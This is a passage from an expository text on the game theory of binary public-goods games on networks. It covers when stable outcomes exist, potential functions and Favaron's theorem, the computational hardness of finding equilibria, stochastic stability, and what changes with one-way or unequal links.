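The smallest example is the line of Ada, Ben and Cleo with k = 2. Suppose Ada and Ben contribute. Each has one contributing neighbour, which 2-dependence allows. Adding Cleo would give Ben two contributing neighbours and break 2-dependence, so the set of Ada and Ben is maximal. But Cleo has only one contributing neighbour, and she needs two before she would rather free-ride. The set is therefore not 2-dominating, and Cleo wants to contribute.

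An outsider may be unable to join a k-dependent set for two reasons. The outsider may already have k neighbours inside it, so that free-riding is the best response. Or the outsider may have fewer than k, but one of them already has k − 1 neighbours inside, the most a member can have. In the second case, the outsider still gains by contributing, because the member's limit does not affect the outsider's payoff. For example, suppose k is 2, Ada and Cleo are each linked only to Ben, and Ada and Ben contribute. Cleo then contributes too, and Ben stops, which leaves Ada and Cleo as the contributors. This conflict cannot arise when k is 1, because any link between an outsider and a member would put both of them over the limit of zero.

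One can also fail to reach a stable set by starting with everybody contributing and removing contributors for as long as the set remains k-dominating. This can happen even in the best-shot game. Suppose four people stand in a line and the two in the middle contribute. If either stopped, the person at the nearer end would have no contributing neighbor, so the set is a minimal dominating set. But each of the two has access to the other's contribution and would rather save the cost, because neither takes into account what their own contribution is worth to the person at the end.

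Every equilibrium is nevertheless both a maximal k-dependent set and a minimal k-dominating set. It is maximal because an outsider who joined would have at least k neighbours inside, too many for a k-dependent set, and minimal because a member who left would have at most k − 1, too few for a k-dominating set. Gairing and colleagues prove that every network has a set with both properties, and an earlier theorem by Favaron also implies that an equilibrium exists.

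### Players with different saturation numbers

When players have different saturation numbers k_i, the same argument, applied to one player at a time, shows that D is an equilibrium exactly when every member i has at most k_i − 1 neighbours in D and every outsider i has at least k_i. Klimm and Stahlberg (2023) study this version of the game in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*. Graph theorists have made the same generalisation, using a function f to give each player their own number, and Zhou showed that Favaron's theorem extends to it.

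A player whose saturation number k_i is 0 never contributes, and one whose k_i is larger than their degree always does. Once a player's choice is certain, we can remove them from the network and analyse a smaller game. Removing a player who always contributes lowers each neighbour's saturation number by one, because that neighbour already has access to one contribution. Removing a player who never contributes leaves the neighbours' saturation numbers unchanged but lowers their degrees.

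This can produce different saturation numbers even if everyone started with the same one. Consider five people in a line with k = 2. The two at the ends always contribute. Removing them leaves three people in a line, where the middle one has a saturation number of 2 and the other two have 1. If the middle one contributes, the other two free-ride, and if the middle one free-rides, they both contribute. Adding back the two at the ends gives one equilibrium with three contributors and another with four.

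Changing the saturation numbers can also swap the roles of contributors and free riders. Let d_i be player i's degree. If D is an equilibrium, the players outside D are the contributors in an equilibrium of another game on the same network, in which player i's saturation number is d_i − k_i + 1. A free rider in the original game has at least k_i neighbours in D, so at most d_i − k_i outside it, which is few enough for the player to contribute in the new game. A contributor in the original game has at most k_i − 1 neighbours in D, so at least d_i − k_i + 1 outside it, which is enough for the player to free-ride. On a ring, the swap turns k = 1 into k = 2, so on the ring of six, equilibria with two or three contributors become equilibria with four or three, respectively. In the network with 128 best-shot equilibria, where everyone has four neighbours, the swap turns k = 1 into k = 4. The new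 game also has 128 equilibria, with between 12 and 16 contributors.

A change in one player's saturation number can affect everybody's choices. Take a star with four leaves, the value function g(m) = 10(1 − 0.5^m) and a cost of 3 for everyone, so that k is 1, and suppose only the hub contributes. If one leaf's cost falls to 2, its saturation number rises to 2. Since it has only one neighbour, it now contributes whatever the hub does. The hub therefore free-rides in every equilibrium, and the other three leaves must also contribute, although their own costs and values have not changed. The number of contributors rises from one to four. If the hub's cost had fallen to 2 instead, both original equilibria (only the hub contributes, or only the leaves do) would have survived, because a hub with four contributing leaves would still free-ride.

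## Why a stable outcome exists and how players reach it

When k is 2 or more, adding contributors to a k-dependent set or removing them from a k-dominating set can end without reaching an equilibrium. But if one player at a time starts or stops contributing when that benefits them, the players always reach an equilibrium. The proof uses a potential function, a single number for the whole network that rises whenever one player makes an improving change.

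### The potential function

For players with saturation numbers k_i, the potential is

P(x) = Σ (k_i − ½)·x_i − Σ x_i·x_j

The first sum runs over players and the second over links. Each contributor adds k_i − ½, and each link between two contributors subtracts 1.

Suppose player i starts contributing and nobody else changes. The first sum grows by k_i − ½, and the second grows by 1 for each of i's contributing neighbours, so P changes by

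k_i − ½ − n_i

Since n_i is a whole number, this is positive if n_i is at most k_i − 1 and negative if n_i is at least k_i. P therefore rises exactly when i prefers to contribute. If i stops contributing, P changes by the same amount with the opposite sign, so it rises exactly when i prefers to free-ride. Every improving move raises P by at least ½.

A network of n players has only 2^n possible sets of contributors, and the players can never return to an earlier set because every move raises P. The moves must therefore end, and they can end only when nobody wants to change, which is a pure equilibrium. The players may all have different saturation numbers, so an equilibrium exists even when their costs and values differ. But links must run both ways, because the single term x_i·x_j accounts for both i's effect on j and j's effect on i.

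### One network, two outcomes

Five players are in a line, numbered from left to right, with k = 2. At first nobody contributes. The players take turns from left to right, each switching if that raises their payoff, and then begin again with player 1. The table omits turns on which nothing changes.

| Player who moves | Contributing neighbours | Choice | Contributors afterwards | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
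| – | – | – | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | starts | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | starts | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | starts | 1, 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | starts | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | starts | all five | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | stops | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | stops | 1, 3, 5 | 4.5 |

Now suppose that players 4 and 5 are contributing at the start, so that P is 2. Player 1 starts contributing, and so does player 2, who has only one contributing neighbour. Player 3 then has two contributing neighbours and stays out. Players 4 and 5 have one each and keep contributing. P has risen to 4, and the game has settled with four contributors instead of three.

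The order of moves also affects the outcome. In the table, player 2 is the first to reconsider after all five have started. If player 3 had reconsidered first, player 3 would have stopped contributing and the other four would have continued.

An equilibrium with a higher potential P can have a lower total payoff. With g(m) = 10(1 − 0.5^m) and a cost of 2, the equilibrium with three contributors has P = 4.5 and a total payoff of 24, while the one with four has P = 4 and a total payoff of 29.5. This happens because P reflects only each player's own incentive to contribute and leaves out the benefit to neighbours.

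In a large random network, the starting point may have less effect on what share of players end up contributing than on which players do. *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games* (2014) uses an approximation for the best-shot game in which the final share depends on the average number of neighbours but not on how many players contributed at first.

### Favaron's theorem

One can also prove existence without tracing players' moves. A set of contributors that maximizes P is an equilibrium because no single player's change can raise P further.

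Favaron had used nearly the same function in 1985 to answer a question from graph theory. Fink and Jacobson had asked whether the smallest k-dominating set in a network can ever be larger than the largest k-dependent set. Favaron considered all the k-dependent sets D and chose one that maximises

k|D| − (number of links inside D)

where |D| is the number of members. Favaron's theorem is that such a set is also k-dominating. It is therefore an equilibrium of the game in which everyone has the saturation number k. It also answers the original question. As Bouchou and Blidia (2014) record, the smallest k-dominating set is never larger than the largest k-dependent one, because one set has both properties.

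A short proof follows from an observation by Puleo. Suppose some outsider had fewer than k neighbours in D. Adding that person would raise the function by at least 1, since it would add k and subtract at most k − 1. The new set might not be k-dependent, because some members might now have k or more neighbours inside it. But removing such a member never lowers the function, since it subtracts k and adds back at least k. Removing them one at a time until none remained would leave a k-dependent set with a higher value than D. This is impossible because D has the highest value of any k-dependent set, so every outsider must have at least k neighbours in D.

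With a common k, Favaron's function is P plus half the number of contributors. This difference matters when a contributor has exactly k contributing neighbours. If that person stops, P rises by ½ but Favaron's function does not change. For Ada, Ben and Cleo in their line with k = 2, Favaron's function is 4 whether all three contribute or only Ada and Cleo do, although Ben would want to stop if all three contributed. Favaron avoids such ties by considering only k-dependent sets, which excludes the case where all three contribute. P needs no such restriction because it rises from 2.5 to 3 when Ben stops.

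### How many moves it takes

Klimm and Stahlberg proved existence differently, and their proof also bounds how long players can take to reach a stable outcome. Bramoullé and Kranton had settled the case k = 1, and Gilboa and Nisan had settled k = 2 and asked about larger values. Favaron's theorem had in effect already answered that question when all players share the same k. Klimm and Stahlberg let each player have a different k_i and showed that the game is equivalent to a congestion game.

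In a congestion game, each player chooses a bundle of resources, such as the roads on a route to work, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every such game has a pure equilibrium. To turn the public-goods game into a congestion game, Klimm and Stahlberg treat every link as a resource that costs nothing if one player uses it and costs each player 1 if both ends use it. A player who contributes uses all of their own links, so their total cost is n_i, the number of neighbours who contribute. A player who free-rides uses a private resource with a fixed cost of k_i − ½. Contributing therefore has the lower cost exactly when n_i is less than k_i. The same condition makes contributing the best response in the original game, so the two games have the same best responses even though their payoffs differ.

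The potential of this congestion game is a cost, and each improving move lowers it by at least ½. It always lies between 0 and 2n², so the players make at most 4n² improving moves. This limit holds for any network, starting point and order of moves.

Klimm and Stahlberg's printed formula for this potential includes the term k_i − ½ for each player who contributes. This appears to be a slip, since in their construction the free riders incur that cost. For a single player with k = 1, starting to contribute is an improvement, but the printed formula would rise from 0 to ½ when it should fall. If the term is applied to the free riders instead, the formula equals Σ(k_i − ½) − P, which falls whenever P rises. The slip does not affect the limit on the number of moves.

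On networks with few links, the limit on moves is much lower. On a ring of 100 people with k = 2, P always lies between 0 and 75, so the players make at most 150 moves, compared with the 40,000 that 4n² would allow. A potential also exists when players can choose how much effort to give and their best responses are linear. However, *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) finds that convergence can be slow, depending on the network's structure.

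### Links of different strengths

Some links may matter more than others. For example, a vaccinated housemate presumably gives more protection than a vaccinated colleague. Klimm and Stahlberg represent this by giving each link a whole-number weight, so a link of weight 3 counts as three ordinary links. Player i then contributes if the weights of their links to contributing neighbours add up to less than k_i.

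An equilibrium still exists, for nearly the same reason as before. Each link between two contributors now lowers the potential P by its weight instead of by 1, and every improving move still raises P by at least ½. However, the range of P grows with the weights. If no weight is above 10, the limit on the number of moves is at most about ten times higher. But a weight with 30 digits is easy to write down, and P may then have so far to rise that getting there in steps of ½ would take impractically long.

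Klimm and Stahlberg proved that finding an equilibrium of the weighted game is PLS-complete. PLS, short for polynomial local search, is a class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve. In these problems, one can quickly compute how good any candidate is and check whether a small change would improve it. A solution always exists, because one can keep making improvements until none is left, but this may take a very long time. The PLS-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Computer scientists know of no such method for PLS-complete problems.

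If players could always reach an equilibrium of the weighted game in a few moves, a computer could find one quickly by simulating those moves. So unless every problem in PLS can be solved quickly, players in some weighted games must take very long to settle, at least from some starting points.

The proof takes a type of congestion game that Ackermann and colleagues had shown to be PLS-complete and turns each game of that type into a public-goods game where every player is linked to every other. Counting players by saturation number solves a fully linked group without weights, but with weights the players no longer respond to a shared total.

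### When players move at the same time

P is certain to rise only if players move one at a time. Suppose six people are all linked to each other, k is 3 and nobody contributes. If everyone decides at the same moment, all six start contributing. Each then has five contributing neighbours, so all six stop. This cycle can repeat forever, and the same happens in any fully linked group with more than k members, as long as k is at least 1.

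Each of the six players expects their own move to raise P by 2.5, so the six moves together would raise it by 15. But when all six start contributing at the same time, they also create 15 links between contributors, which cancel this gain and leave P at 0.

*Using Synchronous Boolean Networks to Model Several Phenomena of Collective Behavior* (Kochemazov and Semenov, 2014) describes the same alternation between nobody acting and everybody acting in networks of "anticonformists", who act unless a certain number of their neighbours acted in the previous step.

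This cycle depends on everyone moving together every time. Suppose instead that each of the six reconsiders with probability one half each day, independently of the others. The probability that exactly three start on the first day is 20/64, or about 31 percent, and the group is then in equilibrium. If more than three start, some will later stop, and if fewer do, others will start later.

The same reasoning applies to any network. Whenever at least one player wants to change, there is some chance that exactly one does so that day, which raises P. So there is some chance that this happens day after day until P can rise no further. However small that chance is, it keeps recurring, so the players eventually reach an equilibrium with probability 1.

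Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, prove that this holds for every network and every mix of saturation numbers, whether players move one at a time or partly together. They conclude that if such a network never settles, there must be another cause. It could be that players imitate each other, or that some want to match their neighbours while others want to do the opposite.

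### Which equilibria survive mistakes

Play can settle at many different equilibria, so the starting point and the order of moves may decide which one the players reach. Given enough time, occasional mistakes can move them from one equilibrium to another. Boncinelli and Pin (2012), in *Stochastic stability in best shot network games*, ask where players spend most of their time. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time players spend there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer.

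The working paper *Stochastic Stability in the Best Shot Game* (2010) begins with five commuters. Ann and Eve are each friends with Bob, Cindy and Dan, and there are no other friendships. Anyone will give a friend a lift, and nobody drives if a friend is driving. This is a best-shot game with two equilibria, one in which Ann and Eve drive and one in which Bob, Cindy and Dan do.

Suppose the only possible mistake is a driver's car breaking down. If only Ann's car fails, her three friends can still ride with Eve, so they do not start driving. The group can switch to the equilibrium with three drivers only if both cars fail together, and it can switch back only if all three drivers' cars fail together. If each car fails on one day in 100, two given cars fail together on one day in 10,000 and three on one day in a million. The equilibrium with three drivers is therefore much harder to leave,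 and it is the only stochastically stable one, although it puts more cars on the road.

Boncinelli and Pin prove that this holds for the best-shot game on any network. If the only mistakes are contributors failing to contribute, the stochastically stable equilibria are those with the most contributors. To get from one equilibrium to another, everyone who contributes only in the first must lapse by mistake. None of them would stop voluntarily, because none of their neighbours can start contributing while they continue. To get back, everyone who contributes only in the second must lapse. These two numbers of lapses differ by the difference in size between the two sets of contributors, so moving from the larger set to the smaller always takes more lapses than moving back.

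The result can greatly narrow the set of equilibria. One network in the working paper has 20 players with four neighbours each and 132 equilibria. Only one equilibrium has the maximum of eight contributors, and only that one survives. If players gain nothing from a second contribution within reach, it also has the lowest total payoff, because everyone has access to the good in all 132 equilibria and total contribution costs are highest in this one.

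The opposite mistake is to contribute unnecessarily, for instance by forgetting the offer of a lift and taking one's own car. If players make only this kind of mistake, every equilibrium is stochastically stable. In the commuters' case, one mistake is enough to move from either equilibrium to the other. If Bob drives by mistake, Ann and Eve can ride with him and leave their cars at home, and Cindy and Dan then have to drive. If Ann drives by mistake in the other equilibrium, the change happens in reverse. Dall'Asta and colleagues had already shown that in the best-shot game, a series of single forced contributions, each followed by best responses, can lead from any equilibrium to any other.

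If both kinds of mistake occur, the outcome depends on how likely each is. Suppose a contributor lapses with probability ε and a free rider contributes by mistake with probability ε^m, so that a larger m makes the second kind rarer. If m is at most 1, every equilibrium is stochastically stable. If m is at least the highest degree in the network, only the equilibria with the most contributors are. For values in between, the result depends on the network. In the commuters' case, both equilibria are stochastically stable if m is at most 2, and for higher m only the one with three drivers is. Boncinelli and Pin expect lapses to be the more common mistake in many real cases, because contributing takes effort and often depends on something that can break, such as a car.

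Stochastic stability describes the very long run. With 250 working days a year, Ann's and Eve's cars would fail on the same day about once in 40 years, and the other three would all fail on the same day about once in 4,000 years. Over a few years, the equilibrium the commuters started with better predicts who drives.

In the best-shot game, the effects of a mistake also stay close to the person who made it. Boncinelli and Pin show that if a contributor stops by mistake, only that person's neighbours may respond. A neighbour starts contributing only if none of their own neighbours contribute, so nobody further away has a reason to stop. If a free rider contributes by mistake, the changes reach at most two links away.

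When k is 2, one person's lapse can change a whole network. Suppose five people stand in a line, and the first, third and fifth each have one extra friend who has no other links. These three friends always contribute, because they have only one neighbour each. In one equilibrium, the first, third and fifth people in the line also contribute. If the first stops, the second is left with one contributing neighbour and starts. The third then has two contributing neighbours and stops, so the fourth starts and the fifth stops. The first has no reason to resume, because the extra friend and the second person in the line are now both contributing.

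This moves the group from an equilibrium with six contributors to one with five, and these are the only two equilibria on this network. Moving back takes at least two lapses, because the third person will not start again while either the second or the fourth contributes. So if lapses are the only mistakes, the equilibrium with fewer contributors is the stochastically stable one. Boncinelli and Pin's result for the best-shot game does not extend to larger k.

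## Where the guarantee of a stable outcome fails

The potential function P rises with every improving move because of three assumptions: marginal gains shrink as contributions accumulate, links run both ways, and a link matters equally to the players at its two ends. If any of these assumptions fails, a game may have no pure equilibrium, and it can be very hard to tell whether a given game has one.

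### Without concave value

The smallest example, from Yu and colleagues, has two players. To illustrate with numbers, suppose Ada and Ben are neighbours and contributing costs each of them 6. Ada gains 5 from the first contribution either of them makes and 7 from the second, so she contributes only if Ben does. Ben gains 7 from the first and 5 from the second, so he contributes only if Ada doesn't. If both contribute, Ben stops, then Ada stops, then Ben starts again and Ada follows him, so none of the four possible outcomes is stable.

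Ben's value is concave and Ada's is convex. Two players like Ben would settle with one of them contributing, and two like Ada would settle with both or neither contributing. The guarantee of a stable outcome can fail when Ben, who wants to differ from his neighbor, is linked to Ada, who wants to match hers.

This can happen even if all players have the same value function. In another example from Yu and colleagues, three people stand in a line, with costs of 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. For each person, the first contribution they have access to adds 1.5 in value, the second adds 3.5 and the third adds 0.5. The person on the left always contributes, because 1.5 and 3.5 are both above 1. The person on the right contributes only if the middle person does. The middle person already has access to the left person's contribution, and so contributes only if the person on the right does not. As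 with Ada and Ben, one of these two always has a reason to change their choice.

If the two ends of the line were also linked, there would be an equilibrium. Yu and colleagues proved that a fully linked group with a shared value function always has one, whatever the function's shape. One can be found by having people join in order of increasing cost until the next person would not gain by joining. Everyone after that person has at least as high a cost, so they stay out too. Everyone who joined has the same marginal gain, which covers even the highest cost among them, so nobody leaves. In the example, the people with costs of 1 and 2 contribute and the third free-rides.

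When links are missing, even players with identical values and costs may have no equilibrium. Klimm and Stahlberg show this with a network of six people. Ada, Ben and Cleo are linked to each other, and each pair of them also shares one friend who has no other links. Suppose everybody contributes if exactly zero or two of their neighbours do, which is the best-response pattern 1 0 1 0 0. A shared friend then contributes whenever the two people they are linked to make the same choice.

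Suppose Ada free-rides. The friend she shares with Ben then contributes exactly when Ben does not, so she gets one contribution from the two of them. The same is true of Cleo and the friend Ada shares with her, so Ada has two contributing neighbours and wants to contribute. By the same reasoning, Ben and Cleo cannot free-ride either. But if all three contribute, so do all three shared friends. Ada, Ben and Cleo then have four contributing neighbours each and want to stop.

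### How hard it is to tell

It is quick to check whether a given set of contributors is an equilibrium by comparing each player's two choices. But n players have 2^n possible sets, and Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any of them is an equilibrium is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a quick check can confirm a "yes", given a solution. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, just as PLS-complete problems are the hardest in PLS. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists.

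The proof is a reduction that turns each case of a known NP-complete problem into a game, so a fast method for the game would also solve the original problem. That problem is whether a network has an independent set of at least s players, where s is 2 or more. In the game, the players on that network play the best-shot game, and a newcomer is linked to all of them. The newcomer contributes if at least one but fewer than s of the others do.

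The newcomer cannot contribute in equilibrium, because everyone else would then free-ride, and the newcomer, with no contributing neighbours, would stop. The newcomer must therefore free-ride, and the contributors among the others form a maximal independent set. Since this set has at least one member, the newcomer is content to free-ride only if the set has s or more. Conversely, any independent set of at least s players can grow into a maximal one, which gives an equilibrium. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the network has an independent set of at least s players. Large independent sets are hard to find, even though it is easy to find some maximal one, and this also makes it hard to find the best equilibrium of some games.

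Everyone except the newcomer has concave value. The newcomer's marginal gains are 0 for the first contribution, 2 for the second, 1 for each further one up to the s-th and 0 after that, with a cost of 0.5. If the first contribution were worth at least 2, the newcomer's value would also be concave and an equilibrium would always exist. So one player with one marginal gain that is too low can make the problem NP-complete.

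Maiti and Dey (2020), in *On Parameterized Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Game*, proved that deciding whether a stable outcome exists remains NP-complete even when everyone has exactly three neighbours and there are only two types of player. One type has concave value with k = 3 and contributes unless all three neighbours do. The other type contributes if at least one neighbour does.

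The reduction starts from a version of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause consists of three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and holds if at least one is met. In the game, each variable has two linked players of the concave type, one for "true" and one for "false". Each clause has a player of the other type, linked to the players for its three conditions.

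If a clause player free-rides in equilibrium, none of their neighbours can be contributing. But each of those neighbours would then have a neighbour who free-rides and would want to contribute, so all the clause players must contribute. Each variable player then contributes exactly when their partner does not, so one of each pair contributes, which makes each variable either true or false. Every clause player also needs a contributing neighbour, so every clause holds. Every equilibrium therefore gives a solution to the logic problem, and every solution gives an equilibrium.

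### Where the problem is easier

These results concern the worst cases, and some kinds of network are much easier. For trees, which are connected networks without loops, Yu and colleagues give a fast method that works for any mix of value functions and costs. It chooses one player as the root and works towards them from the ends of the branches. For each player, it records which choices could be part of an equilibrium, given each choice the next player towards the root might make. For a player with several branches behind them, this requires only the smallest and largest numbers of neighbours in those branches who could contribute. At the root, the method picks a choice that works, then goes back along the branches to fill in everyone else's. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of players times the highest degree.

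Their method of testing each possible number of contributors is also fast for fully linked groups. Yu and colleagues corrected an error that Maiti and Dey found in an earlier version. The corrected result excludes cases in which some player would want to switch roles whether they contribute or free-ride. Ada, who wants to match, is such a player when there is exactly one contributor.

*A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yang and Wang, 2021) extends the fast methods to a class of networks that includes both trees and fully linked groups. These networks consist of fully linked clusters whose members all have the same neighbours outside the cluster, and the links between clusters form no loops. The paper also gives a fast method for networks whose treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree, stays below a fixed limit. Treewidth is 1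 for a tree, 2 for a ring and n − 1 for a fully linked group of n.

Someone who studies only the simplest networks can also miss the problem. Maiti and Dey proved that if all players are identical, every line, ring and fully linked group has a pure equilibrium, whatever the shape of the value function.

Players may also come close to an equilibrium when an exact one does not exist or is hard to find. Yu and colleagues simulated games on a Facebook network of about 4,000 people and 88,000 links, in which some players had concave value and others convex. They had players take turns choosing best responses and kept the most stable outcome from repeated runs. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, no player could gain as much as 0.02 by switching, even in the least stable cases.

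Exact equilibria are more fragile. In *Network games with heterogeneous players*, Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026) study networks that mix players who want to match their neighbours, players who want to differ and players who never change. They prove that large, sparse random networks of this kind almost surely have no pure equilibrium. Such a network may well contain many pairs of people linked only to each other, and a single pair like Ada and Ben rules out a pure equilibrium even if everyone else is content.

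Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which an equilibrium exists. One is that no player who wants to match is linked to a player who wants to differ. Another is that the players who want to match can all settle on one choice, whatever the others do, because each has enough neighbours who also want to match or who always make that choice.

### Which best-response patterns are hard

If all players are identical and never indifferent, the best-response pattern and the network determine the equilibria. When the pattern starts with 0, it is always an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, so researchers ask whether there is also an equilibrium with at least one contributor.

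Yu and colleagues first tried to prove that this problem is hard for identical players by a reduction from finding a clique, a set of players who are all linked to each other. Yang and Wang found a flaw in the proof. Everyone in a clique of three has two neighbours inside the set, but so does everyone in a ring of five, which contains no clique of three, so the two were indistinguishable in the game. In Yang and Wang's replacement, players are indifferent when exactly three neighbours contribute and otherwise prefer to free-ride. The contributors in any equilibrium that has them then form a set in which each player has exactly three neighbours, and deciding whether a network has such a set is NP-complete.

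That proof relies on players being indifferent. Gilboa and Nisan found the first pattern that is hard without indifferent players, 0 1 0 0 0 …, in which a player contributes only if exactly one neighbour does. Contributors then come in linked pairs, and no free rider can have exactly one contributing neighbour. A line must therefore have a pair at each end and a single free rider between neighbouring pairs, so the number of people must be two more than a multiple of three. On a ring, the number must be a multiple of three. Deciding whether a general network has such an arrangement is NP-complete.

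The table gives the difficulty of some typical patterns on networks with two-way links.

| Best-response pattern | When a player contributes | Is there an equilibrium with a contributor? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 … | fewer than three neighbours do | always |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 … | at least three do | quick to decide |
| 1 0 1 0 1 0 …, alternating forever | an even number do | quick to decide |
| 0 0 0 1 0 0 … | exactly three do | NP-complete |
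| 0 0 1 1 0 0 … | two or three do | NP-complete |
| 1 0 1 0 0 0 … | none or two do | NP-complete |

For the second pattern, one can start with everybody contributing and keep removing anyone who has fewer than three contributing neighbours. The people who remain form the largest possible set of contributors. If nobody remains, no equilibrium has contributors.

Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, explain why the endlessly alternating pattern is computationally easy. Player i contributes exactly when an even number of neighbours do, so x_i + n_i must be odd for every player. This gives one linear equation modulo 2 per player, and Gaussian elimination solves these equations quickly.

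The problem becomes hard when the alternating pattern 1 0 1 0 … is cut off and followed only by zeros. In the network of Ada, Ben, Cleo and their three shared friends, everyone has two or four neighbours. If the pattern alternates forever, people contribute whenever an even number of their neighbours do, so all six contributing is an equilibrium. Under the pattern 1 0 1 0 0 0 …, people contribute only when exactly zero or two of their neighbours do. Those with four contributing neighbours would then want to stop, and no other arrangement is an equilibrium either.

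Gilboa and Nisan left the patterns 1 1 1 0 0 0 … and 1 0 1 0 0 0 … open. The existence proof for concave value settles the first. Klimm and Stahlberg proved that the decision problem is NP-complete for the second, and for any pattern in which a player contributes only if either none or exactly k of their neighbours do, where k is a fixed number of at least two.

Gilboa (2023), in *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games*, independently proved that 1 0 1 0 0 0 … is hard and completed the classification for patterns that end in zeros. Such a pattern is NP-complete unless it is all zeros or a run of ones followed by zeros. The guarantee therefore requires the marginal gain to fall below the cost once and stay there, as it does with concave value, and not just that people stop contributing once there are many contributions. Gilboa leaves open most patterns that contain infinitely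 many ones, and games in which players can be indifferent.

### One-way links

Papadimitriou and Peng give two examples of benefits that go only one way. Cleaner air in a city does not help a neighbouring city upwind. A driver can give a lift to a colleague who lives on the way to work, but the colleague might have to make a long detour to return the favour. López-Pintado began the study of public-goods games with one-way links in 2013, using the best-shot game, in which a player contributes if and only if nobody whose contributions reach them is contributing.

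Suppose Ada's contribution reaches only Ben, Ben's reaches only Cleo and Cleo's reaches only Ada. At least one of them must contribute in equilibrium, because if nobody did, everyone would want to start. If Ada contributes, Ben free-rides. Cleo then receives nothing from Ben, so she contributes. But her contribution reaches Ada, who now wants to stop. The argument is the same whoever contributes first, so this one-way ring of three has no pure equilibrium.

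In a stable outcome on any one-way ring, each player must do the opposite of the player before, which is possible only if the number of players is even. The potential function does not work here because it has a single term for each link, which is correct only if the effect runs both ways.

Larger saturation numbers do not help. Add k − 1 people whose contributions reach all three members of the ring but who receive nothing from anyone. They always contribute, so Ada, Ben and Cleo each need only one more contribution before they would rather free-ride, and they are back in the best-shot game. Papadimitriou and Peng use this device to show that with one-way links, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for every saturation number of 1 or more. The only easy patterns are those that start with 0, those that consist entirely of ones and the one that alternates forever starting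 with 1. (They count nobody contributing as an equilibrium.)

For the best-shot game, their proof again starts from 3-SAT and attaches a one-way ring of three people to each clause. If one member receives a contribution from outside the ring, that person free-rides, the next contributes and the third free-rides, so the ring settles. The rest of the network delivers this outside contribution only if the clause is satisfied.

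If one-way links form no loops, however, there is exactly one equilibrium, whatever the shape of the value function. For example, when a town on a river cleans up the water, only the towns downstream benefit. The town furthest upstream has a single best choice, which determines what the next town does, and so on down the river.

An equilibrium with randomised choices always exists, even on the one-way ring of three. If access to a contribution is worth 1 and contributing costs c, a player is willing to randomise when the previous player abstains with probability c, so everyone contributes with probability 1 − c. When c is 0.2, each player contributes 80 percent of the time and goes without the good with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Finding such equilibria can be hard on larger one-way networks. Papadimitriou and Peng proved that finding even an approximate one in the best-shot game is PPAD-hard.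 Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one for the hardest of them.

*Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) limits how many people each contributor can share with, as the number of free seats in a car would. A contributor with more potential beneficiaries than this limit, k, must choose among them. Value is still best-shot, so k is not a saturation number.

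With two-way links, a pure equilibrium is guaranteed for every sharing limit. With one-way links and a limit of one person, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete in general, but Deligkas and colleagues found a fast method for networks in which everyone can reach everyone else by following links. Such a network has an equilibrium exactly when it contains an even-sized group whose members can all reach each other through links within the group. If the limit is two or more, the problem is NP-complete even for these networks.

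The one-way ring of three contains no such even-sized group. If Ada's contribution could also reach Cleo, the two would form one, because Cleo's already reaches Ada. With a limit of one, Ada and Ben could then both contribute and share with Cleo, who would free-ride. Ben would have no reason to stop contributing, because Ada shares with Cleo instead of him. Ada gains nothing by changing whom she shares with, so this outcome is stable.

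### Neighbours who matter unequally

Even with two-way links and strategic substitutes, there may be no equilibrium if neighbours' contributions matter unequally. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, proved that a network guarantees a pure equilibrium for every yes-or-no game of strategic substitutes if and only if it is bipartite. A network is bipartite if its players can be split into two groups so that every link runs between the groups. Equivalently, it contains no ring with an odd number of players. Trees and even rings are bipartite, but a triangle is not.

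When actions are strategic substitutes, a game on a bipartite network always has a pure equilibrium. If the network's two sides are called left and right, a left player gains more by contributing when more right players free-ride, and a right player gains more by free-riding when more left players contribute. Contributing on the left and free-riding on the right are therefore strategic complements, and games of strategic complements always have a pure equilibrium. The line of three with costs of 1, 2 and 3 is bipartite and has no pure equilibrium, but it is not a counterexample, because its marginal gains rise from 1.5 to 3.5 and so its actions are not strategic substitutes.

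For every network that is not bipartite, Neary constructs a game without an equilibrium. On a triangle, Ada's net gain from contributing is 1.5 if neither neighbour contributes. It falls by 2 if Cleo contributes and by 1 if Ben does, so Ada contributes exactly when Cleo does not, whatever Ben does. Similar payoffs make Ben do the opposite of Ada, and Cleo the opposite of Ben. As on the one-way ring, three people cannot all satisfy these conditions at once. In larger networks, Neary builds the same game around an odd ring and gives everyone else payoffs that make them always free-ride.

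This does not contradict the existence of equilibria under concave value, because Neary's theorem implies only that *some* game of strategic substitutes on a triangle has no equilibrium. When all neighbours count equally, a triangle has an equilibrium for every saturation number.

In Neary's game, the link between Ada and Cleo matters twice as much to Ada as to Cleo. Klimm and Stahlberg's weighted links also differ in importance, but each matters equally to the players at both ends, so the potential function still works. A one-way link is the most unequal case, since it matters to only one of the two players. In a less extreme case, a frail patient's safety may depend heavily on whether a nurse is vaccinated, while the patient's vaccination matters much less to the nurse.

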